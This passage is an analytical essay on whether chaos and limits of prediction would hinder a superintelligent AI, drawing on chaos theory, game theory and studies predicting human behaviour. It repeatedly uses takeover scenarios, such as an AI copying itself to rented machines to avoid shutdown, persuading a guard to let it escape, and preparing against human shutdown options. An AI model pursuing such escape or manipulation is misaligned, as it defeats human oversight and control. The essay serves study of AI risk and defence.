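But an AI rarely needs to predict individual neurons. It may be unable to predict the exact activity in the guard's brain on Monday morning, but it can tell from the duty roster that he will be at his post. If he has strong reasons to stay there, many different brain states will lead him to do so. Chaos is most likely to affect his choice when he is almost equally inclined to stay or leave, because a tiny difference could then decide it. The brain as a whole is also more stable than its parts might suggest. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable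 like the weather?* explains that the brain has many feedback loops that amplify disturbances, and describes as remarkable the fact that it stays in balance nearly all the time.

Heninger similarly allows that the parts of the brain that matter for a decision may not be chaotic, and that chaotic activity may have stable statistics. He adds that people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, because their brains are alike. He still thinks some aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts says on another page of the same investigation that the evidence was less clear than it had hoped, and concludes that chaos is at least possible at almost every scale relevant to human behaviour.

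Heninger also suspects that the brain makes use of chaos, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis in which two neuroscientists found that chaotic activity could help the brain work out probabilities, for example when sights and sounds leave it unclear where an object is. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson doubted that chaos could do anything for the brain that a random number generator could not. The commenter agreed that nobody could forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thought it was crazy to expect this anyway.

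The evidence about societies is weaker still. Heninger thinks markets are probably somewhat chaotic, but he prefers to explain their unpredictability by how traders look for patterns in prices and respond to them. Traffic may also be chaotic at times, although city planners try to keep it flowing smoothly. Nobody has measured a Lyapunov time for a society, so we can't use the formula to calculate when a political forecast must fail.

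Chaos most undermines stories in which a long chain of exact events leads to disaster. In Heninger's example, an AI in a box says something that makes you use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a sequence of events, too complex for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. If each event depends on the precise outcome of the one before, a single chaotic link can ruin the plan. Heninger calls such stories ridiculous but acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on them.

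### Planning without a long forecast

Humans can make plans despite living among the same chaotic systems an AI would face. They build bridges and have travelled to the moon by relying on things they can predict, and an AI could do the same. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson applied this argument to an AI built only to answer questions. If people asked it for a plan, it would give them one that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

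The argument from chaos therefore has to be about particular tasks. Heninger compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence doesn't help. In chess, people played far below the best possible level, and computers overtook them. In pinball, nobody can calculate where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. Chaos theory can show that some tasks are like pinball, but not that few of the others are like chess. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down could look for a plan made up of chess-like tasks.

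An AI might also control a system that it can't forecast. In the doubling game, suppose you want to keep the number close to the sequence that starts at 0.300. After each step, you can measure the number to within 0.001 and nudge it back. The nudge leaves an error of at most 0.001, which doubles to 0.002 before the next correction. Nudges of no more than 0.003 will keep the number close to the sequence forever, although a forecast from a single measurement fails within about eight steps. A chaotic system can even be easier to steer than an ordinary one, since a small push soon has a large effect.

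This kind of control has to be continuous. Heninger notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day to control it. AI Impacts suggests that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, provided the signals reach them faster than the Lyapunov time. For chaos in neurons, that would mean signals less than a second apart. An AI trying to change someone's mind over several weeks could send far fewer signals and rely on the steadier parts of human behaviour.

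Commenters on Heninger and Johnson pointed out two ways in which people could interfere with such control. First, if chaos in a person's mind meant that an AI had to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear its influence. The AI would then be in the position of someone who had measured the number once and could no longer nudge it. Second, if people notice and correct changes faster than the AI does, they can cancel its small pushes with much less intelligence than it has.

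### Long plans among many people

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) use the limits of prediction to question whether a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They assume for the sake of argument that an AI could far outperform people in many fields and carry out plans lasting years, but they doubt it would be much better than people at making those plans.

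Barak and Edelman describe how forecasting error grows with the time horizon until it matches that of a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming that next month's weather will be average for the season. More skill, data and computation improve the forecast up to that point, but beyond it even the best forecaster does no better than the rule. They expect this point to arrive early enough to matter for long plans in society, because such plans usually involve many people who are hard to predict individually and who react to each other. They call such systems chaotic because small changes can have large effects, but don't claim that they meet the formal definition.

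Heninger agrees with much of this but adds that finding the best rule of thumb, and knowing when to use it, can take a great deal of skill. The skill needed for the best possible performance therefore doesn't have to fall as the horizon lengthens, even though the benefit of additional intelligence does.

Barak and Edelman then argue that the AI's human opponents would have AI too, including systems with only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a given specification. People can judge this work when it is finished, but they can't confidently judge a strategy for the next decade until someone has carried it out. In their view, the relevant contest is between people aided by short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals, which may have short-term systems of its own.

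Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could understand the reason and check whether it worked. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only a huge tree of moves and replies could justify. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful in the real world, where unexpected events soon make most of the tree irrelevant. They therefore expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but AI chief executives to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

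They support this with the average cognitive scores of Swedish men in different occupations, which Dal Bó and colleagues took from army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
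| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on average than politicians and chief executives, whose decisions have longer horizons. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They doubt that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much those companies pay their chief executives.

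These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence. They show who gets each job, not how much better a cleverer person would do it. Heninger points out that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma. Someone chosen for both will seldom be in the top 0.1 percent for either. The scores of chief executives also rise with company size, whereas one would expect them to fall if intelligence mattered less when more people were involved. And the differences between Swedish men are small compared with the difference the thought experiment assumes between people and a superintelligence.

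The argument about the contest is stronger because it doesn't depend on the Swedish figures, but it requires short-term AI to be nearly as useful as AI with long-term goals in the areas that decide the outcome. Barak and Edelman give several reasons to expect this. Developers can train short-term systems more easily, because a system that waits years for a reward gets very little information about which of its actions were good. Developers may also be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. For defence, Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI to write software and prove mathematically that it is secure, which would make hacking much harder.

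Heninger thinks that people aided by narrow AI would probably still lose to a superintelligence, because many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. He thinks Barak and Edelman show that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. One of their readers added that an AI has to find only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would need to show that no long-term strategy would give it a significant advantage.

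The AI may not need a long plan. Barak and Edelman have in mind takeovers that involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. An AI that copies itself to rented machines, as in the shutdown story, might need only a few hours. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, so their case against this story depends on how well people secure their computers and gets little support from the limits of long-range prediction.

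### How close people are to the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Barak and Edelman. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that people already perform near the limit in some of the tasks that matter most. They reject the idea of an AI more intelligent than people who use AI. Machines beat people easily at chess because people calculate slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove because the events are partly random.

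Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that these predictions are hard to make precise, and they don't say how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

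Irreducible error could leave even a superintelligence little room for improvement. Suppose that each event in a series has a 70 percent chance of happening, and that the forecaster's penalty is again the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Always forecasting 70 percent gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while always forecasting 65 percent gives 0.2125. A superintelligence could therefore improve on the 65 percent forecast by only 0.0025.

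But an event may have a 70 percent chance only relative to what a particular forecaster knows. An election that looks uncertain from the polls might look much less uncertain to an AI that had read the voters' private messages. A forecaster who has only the polls can't reduce the error, but better data would remove part of it. Undecided voters and events between the forecast and the vote would still be hard to predict.

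*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since evolution did not select people to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest. It also questions whether there is a single human level. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting political events. Later, the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the human limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010.

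People have been wrong about the limit before, but this history doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because improvements could continue until forecasters were very close to the limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't established how much is left either, since they predict that people are near the limit without measuring where it is.

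Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* offers some evidence that most people forecast well below the limit set by chaos. He accepts that noise builds up over time and that forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But in a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts grew exponentially, as they do in pinball, tripling the horizon would mean cubing the ratio of tolerable error to initial error, for example from a thousand to a billion. Superforecasters can hardly have had data a million times more accurate than everyone else's, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so something other than chaos must have limited the other participants.

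Sotala thinks an AI could improve further by considering more causes at once. He cites research suggesting that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually keep track of about three causal factors. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would change after socialism. The errors he did make came from the government being more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had said. An AI could have included the government's caution as another factor, if it had thought of it. Sotala leaves open how large the advantage would be, and his comparison between superforecasters and other people doesn't show that anything could do much better than teams of superforecasters.

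We have less evidence about persuasion. Barak and Edelman are sceptical of superhuman manipulation, and they point out that a person's greater intelligence helps little in getting a dog to give up a bone. Heninger suggests a comparison with the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved, but he had not made the comparison. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson thought that people are so easy to manipulate that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do it.

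Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in many tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing at stake. Some tests only ask people whether they believe a claim, and others ask them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without an AI's help. Persuading a guard to let an AI escape would be much harder if he knew that he would lose his job and might endanger everyone. But their prediction only covers persuading people to act against their own interests, and an AI with money could offer the guard something he wants or convince him that the request is harmless.

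## Whether people can make themselves unpredictable on purpose

Chaos may make people hard to predict without any effort on their part, but they can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. The simplest way is to let a coin decide what they do. This works even against a predictor that understands them perfectly, though it protects them less than it seems to.

### Holmes and Moriarty

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, hoping to cross to the continent and escape Professor Moriarty, who is following him and will kill him if they meet. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Moriarty can expect Holmes to go to Dover, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can expect that too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on. The economist Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible, used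 the story to show that two opponents could go on outguessing each other forever. Greater intelligence doesn't end the outguessing if each man can follow every step of the other's reasoning.

In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem with a mixed strategy. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) describes their table of what each outcome is worth to Moriarty. He gets 100 if he kills Holmes, 0 if Holmes survives but is stuck at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes reaches the continent.

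| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Let q be the probability that Holmes goes on to Dover. Moriarty can expect 100q if he goes to Dover, and −50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 150q if he goes to Canterbury. Both equal 40 when q = 0.4. If Holmes goes to Dover with a probability of 40 percent, Moriarty can't get more than 40 on average, even if he knows these odds. Any other odds would let Moriarty get more by choosing the right station. Holmes could do this by glancing at his watch and getting off at Canterbury if the second hand is in the first 36 seconds of the minute.

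By the same calculation, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60 percent. The two men then meet at Dover 24 percent of the time and at Canterbury another 24 percent. This is why von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London, a line quoted in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*. Holmes reaches the continent 16 percent of the time, and in the remaining 36 percent he is alive at Canterbury. In Conan Doyle's version, he gets off there and watches Moriarty's train go past.

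Holmes's odds protect him only if the table accurately reflects what Moriarty wants. If Moriarty cared only about killing him, and knew the odds, he would always go to Canterbury and would succeed 60 percent of the time. Holmes should toss a fair coin against such an opponent.

### Matching pennies

The game would then be the same as matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. One wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose you are trying to avoid a match and you toss your penny instead of choosing a side. If your opponent plays heads with probability q, the chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. Your opponent's intelligence can only change q, which doesn't affect the result. You will lose half the rounds on average against anyone who can't foresee how the coin will land. You could still be unlucky, with about a 3 percent chance of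 losing 60 or more rounds out of 100.

Von Neumann proved that this kind of protection extends from matching pennies to any game in which two players each have a finite list of options and one's gain is the other's loss (*Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, Theorem of the Day). Each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, and the opponent has one that prevents anything better.

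The AI that can run in only one of two places is playing matching pennies with the people who want to stop it. It had a counter to each human response, for a result of 1, but no single plan could guarantee it more than 0. If both sides can randomise, both figures become one half. People who toss a coin to decide whether to cut the power or close the rented accounts will stop the AI half the time, provided it has to commit itself before the coin lands. Even with a perfect model of their minds, the AI could do no better, because the choice depends on the coin.

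### What the coin leaves exposed

Flipping a coin keeps the AI from predicting which option people will choose, but it doesn't improve the options. Suppose the AI already has backups for its power supply and its accounts, and has enough resources left to strengthen one of them. The next table gives the chance that people stop the AI.

| | AI strengthens its power supply | AI strengthens its accounts |
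|---|---|---|
| People cut the power | 5% | 10% |
| People close the accounts | 10% | 5% |

If people choose by tossing a coin, their chance of defeating the AI is 7.5 percent whatever the AI does, compared with 5 percent if it could foresee their choice. The coin helps them a little, but the AI still survives more than nine times in ten because it had made both options poor beforehand.

In other cases people shouldn't randomise. Suppose cutting the power works 60 percent of the time when the AI prepares for it and 80 percent when it doesn't, while closing the accounts never works more than 20 percent of the time. People should then cut the power. The AI can predict this and prepare, but they still have a 60 percent chance of success. If they chose between the two by tossing a coin and the AI prepared for a power cut, their chance would be at most 40 percent.

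The result of the toss also has to stay secret until the AI has committed itself. If cutting the power requires electricians and closing the accounts requires lawyers, the laboratory would have to call both, because calling only one would reveal the result. People have to obey the coin, too. If they toss again whenever they dislike the result, their preferences determine the choice, and the AI may be able to predict those preferences.

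The coin must be unpredictable too. Scriven noted that someone who picks at random from n options cuts a predictor's chance of success to 1/n, but that dice are predictable in principle. He recommended a quantum randomiser, whose outcome nobody can predict even in principle on the view of quantum theory he thought best supported. An ordinary coin may be good enough, because a predictor would have to measure the toss and finish its calculation before the coin landed. Random numbers from a computer can be riskier. Many programs calculate them from a starting value by a fixed rule, so an AI that learns both can work out every number that follows. An AI that controls the computer can also choose the result itself.

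### People without a coin

Scriven thought that people without a randomising device could fairly easily invent a mental procedure that was no more predictable than a roulette wheel. Two machines that engineers at Bell Labs built in the 1950s suggest that most people are more predictable than that when they simply try to choose at random.

The first was D. W. Hagelbarger's, which *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes as a relay machine that played penny-matching against people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler version. In a 1953 memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, he wrote that it was closer to "Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins marbles by guessing whether other boys are holding an odd or an even number. He judges how cunning each boy is,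 and so how far the boy will reason before choosing. A simpleton who has just won with an even number will switch to odd, while a slightly cleverer boy will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious, and stay with even.

Shannon's machine did something similar without judging how cunning the player was. It distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched choices between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the player then repeated their last choice or switched. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise, it played at random. A player who had twice switched after two straight losses would therefore be likely to lose by switching again.

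Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) calls an online imitation of the machine very difficult to beat. Bailey, who wrote another that guesses which side of a window the player will click next, warns that players will find it hard to keep its score down. Neither reports a controlled experiment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says a program that guessed which of two keys his students would press next was usually right roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time. Against one student, who said he had just used his free will, it was right only 50 percent of the time.

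If an AI could predict people's choice between the power and the accounts 70 percent of the time, their chance of stopping it would fall from 50 to 30 percent. But these programs learn from a record of one player making the same choice many times. Someone who tries only once to shut down an AI leaves no such record, so the AI would have to rely on information about other people or about that person's other decisions.

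A machine that predicts its opponent can also become predictable, because acting on patterns in the opponent's play puts patterns into its own play that another machine can find. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both machines in software. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's even though it was simpler, and a small predictor the researchers designed beat them both.

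### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Players can sometimes become unpredictable to each other without flipping a coin to choose their moves. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) imagine two people, A and B, who play matching pennies once a day. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

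Suppose B has been alternating, so A expects tails and decides to play tails. If B is a good predictor, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Any forecasts that lead both players to a definite choice fail in the same way. For both to predict well, at least one must plan to randomise, and the other must know the odds.

But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B thinks A will play heads with a probability of 12.7 percent, and let u be the worth of each outcome to B. Then she is indifferent only if

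0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake).

If her tastes could have been any numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Only finitely many sequences of play could have come before any given day, so she could have reached only finitely many forecasts that day. The probability that she is ever indifferent is therefore also zero, and on each day at least one player's forecast is bad.

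This simple version assumes that neither player thinks about later days. The economist James Jordan used the same kind of argument for such players in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead and might therefore follow complicated strategies that are easier to predict. If both players learned to predict each other, both forecasts would eventually be nearly right for a long run of days. Either player can secure an average gain close to zero by tossing a coin, and one player's gains are almost exactly the other's losses, so neither can expect to gain much. If A were almost certain to play heads on some day, B would foresee it and expect a large gain. Both must therefore randomise throughout the run. Foster and Young show that, for a long enough run, this again requires payoffs with a probability of zero.

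The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, both players use all their options with some probability. Small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, shift the payoffs, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and learn only from each other's actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Foster and Young's manuscript describes bad forecasts in almost every period, while the abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), makes the weaker claim that they occur "a positive fraction of the time".

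An AI could escape this result in several ways. The theorem requires only that someone fails to predict, and that could be the human. An AI that had read people's private messages would know more than their actions reveal. People are also not perfectly rational. The proof depends on exact indifference between two options, but a person can toss a coin whenever the options seem about equally good. The theorem is also about the players' own forecasts. Foster and Young point out that an onlooker may still find regularities in their average behaviour, and under one simple learning rule the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium.

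### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion. The players in their model start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by the rules of probability, and choose whatever is best given the updated beliefs. They learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that those beliefs give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small.

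The economist John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young illustrate the difficulty with two players who each believe the other is tossing a biased coin and try to learn the bias. On almost any day, each player's estimate makes one side of the penny look slightly better, so each plays that side for certain. Neither is tossing a coin, and both have given zero probability to what the other is really doing.

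The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies such that the best strategy for someone who believes the others are using strategies from the set is also in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the strategy that continues to cooperate unless the other defects. The best reply to an unknown member of this set is also a member. But adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. A player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, so two players who predict each other would each need to be more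 powerful than the other. Lewis and Richardson found the same difficulty when they asked whether Scriven's predictor and avoider could both finish their calculations.

Leike and colleagues get around this problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. If the oracle answers at random with equal odds, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. A counterpredictive person could defy an announcement of "50 percent" by acting every time, but this program can't, because at exactly 50 percent it receives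 only a random answer.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set that includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about the set. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A computer can produce a series of approximations that eventually come as close as desired, but nobody can tell how long that will take.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the earlier paper, which two of them had co-written, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also explain why their solution doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Foster and Young's proof needs payoffs that can shift by any real number, whereas here the possible strategies and games form a list that a computer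 could in principle work through. The oracle's answers to borderline questions are also flexible enough to make two options exactly equal in value, so players can be truly indifferent. One of Nachbar's conditions requires that for every randomising strategy there is a deterministic one that only picks actions the randising one might have picked. The set of strategies here doesn't meet this condition because it contains one that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on the list would do. Every deterministic program is on the list, so this strategy eventually contradicts each of them.

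When players like these know they are playing matching pennies and care mostly about the present round, they eventually choose heads or tails at random with nearly equal odds. Each has then learned the other's odds, which counts as prediction in Kalai and Lehrer's sense, but still can't guess the other's next choice much better than chance.

If the players don't know the game, they may not even get this far. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other, who wants the pennies to differ, always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though he could win them all by playing the opposite of the pattern. He started out nearly certain that any departure from heads would lose him every future reward, so he never tries tails and never learns that he was wrong. A method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player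 picks one of his hypotheses at random, with odds that match how likely he thinks each one is, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player's strategy is almost the best possible reply to the others approaches 100 percent over time.

Most of this machinery is for equally powerful players, and an AI far more capable than people wouldn't need it. The AI could learn how people behave if its own beliefs contained a grain of truth, whether or not theirs did. If some computer program could act as people do, an idealised AI that gave every such program some probability would learn the odds of people's next action, given enough rounds. A single attempt at shutdown gives the AI no earlier rounds to learn from, and if people decide by tossing a coin, it can learn only the odds.

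## How well human behaviour has been predicted

Scott Aaronson's program usually predicted 70 to 80 percent of his students' choices between two keys correctly. Maia-3 matches 57 percent of human chess moves, which is more impressive because a player often has 30 or more legal moves. Such a percentage means little unless you know how often simple guessing would be right and how consistently people behave.

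### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the share of forecasts that come true. If three in ten guards refuse an order, someone who predicts that every guard will obey is right 70 percent of the time without being able to tell which guards will refuse.

Correlation, written r, measures how well a forecaster can tell people apart. It is 1 if outcomes rise in a straight line with the forecasts, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It does not measure whether the forecasts are the right size, so a forecaster whose figures are all exactly double the outcomes still scores 1.

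Variance explained (R²) penalises forecasts for being too high or too low. It equals 1 − E/B, where E is the sum of the forecaster's squared errors and B is the sum for someone who forecasts the average for everybody. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than forecasting the average. When the forecasts come from the best-fitting straight line, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4 percent of the variance.

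The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared penalty from the earlier examples. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

People also change some of their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later, so a single set of forecasts can't match both sets of answers. The highest accuracy a forecast can reach given this inconsistency is called the noise ceiling. Researchers often allow for the inconsistency by dividing a model's accuracy by the share of answers that people repeat. If a model gets 72 percent right and people repeat 82 percent of their answers, its normalised accuracy is about 0.88.

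That calculation can make a model look closer to the ceiling than it is. Suppose everyone has a favourite answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90 percent of the time, at random. A person's answers in two sessions will then match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. But a forecaster who knew everyone's favourites would be right 90 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The ceiling here is therefore 90 percent, and a model that is right 72 percent of the time has reached four fifths of it.

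The 90 percent ceiling, like irreducible error, depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that could tell when people were about to give the answer they give less often would therefore exceed it.

### The next choice in an experiment

In *Centaur* (2024, published in Nature in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues aimed to build a single model that could predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They then tested it on participants they had left out of the training. In nearly every experiment, Centaur gave a higher probability to these people's actual choices than specialised psychological models did. It could also predict choices in some altered experiments, such as a familiar task with a new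 cover story.

Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from everything they have done so far in the experiment. In many of the experiments, that is a long run of similar choices, such as picking among the same few slot machines. Shannon's penny-matching machine had the same advantage, a record of one player repeatedly facing the same decision.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition, arguing that it proposes no mechanism for how people think and would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not humans had produced them. On this view, Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

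The critique acknowledges that someone who only wants forecasts might be happy with that. An AI doesn't need a theory of the guard's mind if it already knows what he will do. The objection matters more when the AI does something to him that nobody has tried before, because the old regularities may not continue and the AI would need some idea of why they held.

### Digital twins of particular people

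A digital twin is a model built from one person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built twins of about 1,000 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to predict how that person would answer surveys.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports normalised accuracies for this kind of interview study. The twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and 0.86 when the model was also given the person's answers to other surveys. A model given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the long interview improved accuracy, but demographic facts alone gave most of it. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games, which measure how people share and risk money.

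Another project, Twin-2K-500, used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over four waves, its 2,058 American respondents answered 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and reactions to prices. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from these answers were right about 72 percent of the time, or 0.88 after normalisation. These are the figures used above to show how normalising can mislead.

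Digital twins do much worse at telling people apart when the new questions differ from the ones used to build them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 on such questions. A forecast scores 1 if it matches the true answer, and the score falls to 0 as the forecast moves towards the far end of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, someone who always predicted the middle would score 0.75.

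Twins that knew only a person's demographic details scored 0.746 for accuracy, and adding hundreds of the person's other answers improved this by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation between twins and people, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variance. The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they imitated.

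A twin can therefore be roughly right about nearly everyone because it captures what people in general say. An AI looking for the one guard who would help it escape needs to know how he differs from other guards, and the study found that twins capture little of this. A more capable model might learn more from the same answers, but an AI preparing in secret couldn't ask people 500 questions and would have to use existing records. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that published work lacked twins built from such data, including the mixed records that companies collect through loyalty programmes and customer databases.

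### How children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested forecasts over a much longer period. Its organisers gave researchers data collected from birth to age nine on 4,242 children in American cities, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the children's school grades, their perseverance and whether their families were short of necessities. The organisers held back some of the outcomes to score the predictions.

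*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes and that even the best predictions were not very accurate. The best predictions explained about 20 percent of the variance in grades and hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model that used a few facts about each family.

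The size of the teams' errors depended strongly on which family they were predicting and only weakly on the method they used. Different methods made large errors on the same children, so a more sophisticated method would have improved the predictions only slightly.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They spoke separately to the young person and the main carer about the young person's life since birth. They also divided prediction error mathematically into two parts. One part would remain even if forecasters knew the best possible rule for turning the available data into predictions. The other arises because forecasters must learn that rule from a limited number of cases.

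Suppose a girl is 12 when her mother falls ill, and her grades collapse as a result. No rule applied to data that stop at age nine can predict this unless the data already contained signs of the illness. If such signs existed but appeared in only five of the families studied, a better rule would exist, but five examples would be too few to learn it from. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that we should expect unpredictability in such tasks.

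The teams worked before today's language models existed, and much can change in a child's life in six years. An AI that kept receiving new information would learn of the mother's illness when it happened. The challenge therefore casts more doubt on plans that depend on knowing how particular people's lives will go than on predictions of how a guard will answer a message tomorrow.

### The average of a crowd

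Much of what makes individuals hard to predict cancels out in a large group. If each of 1,000 guards has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing an order, then about 95 percent of the time between 27 and 33 percent of them will refuse, even though nobody can predict which ones.

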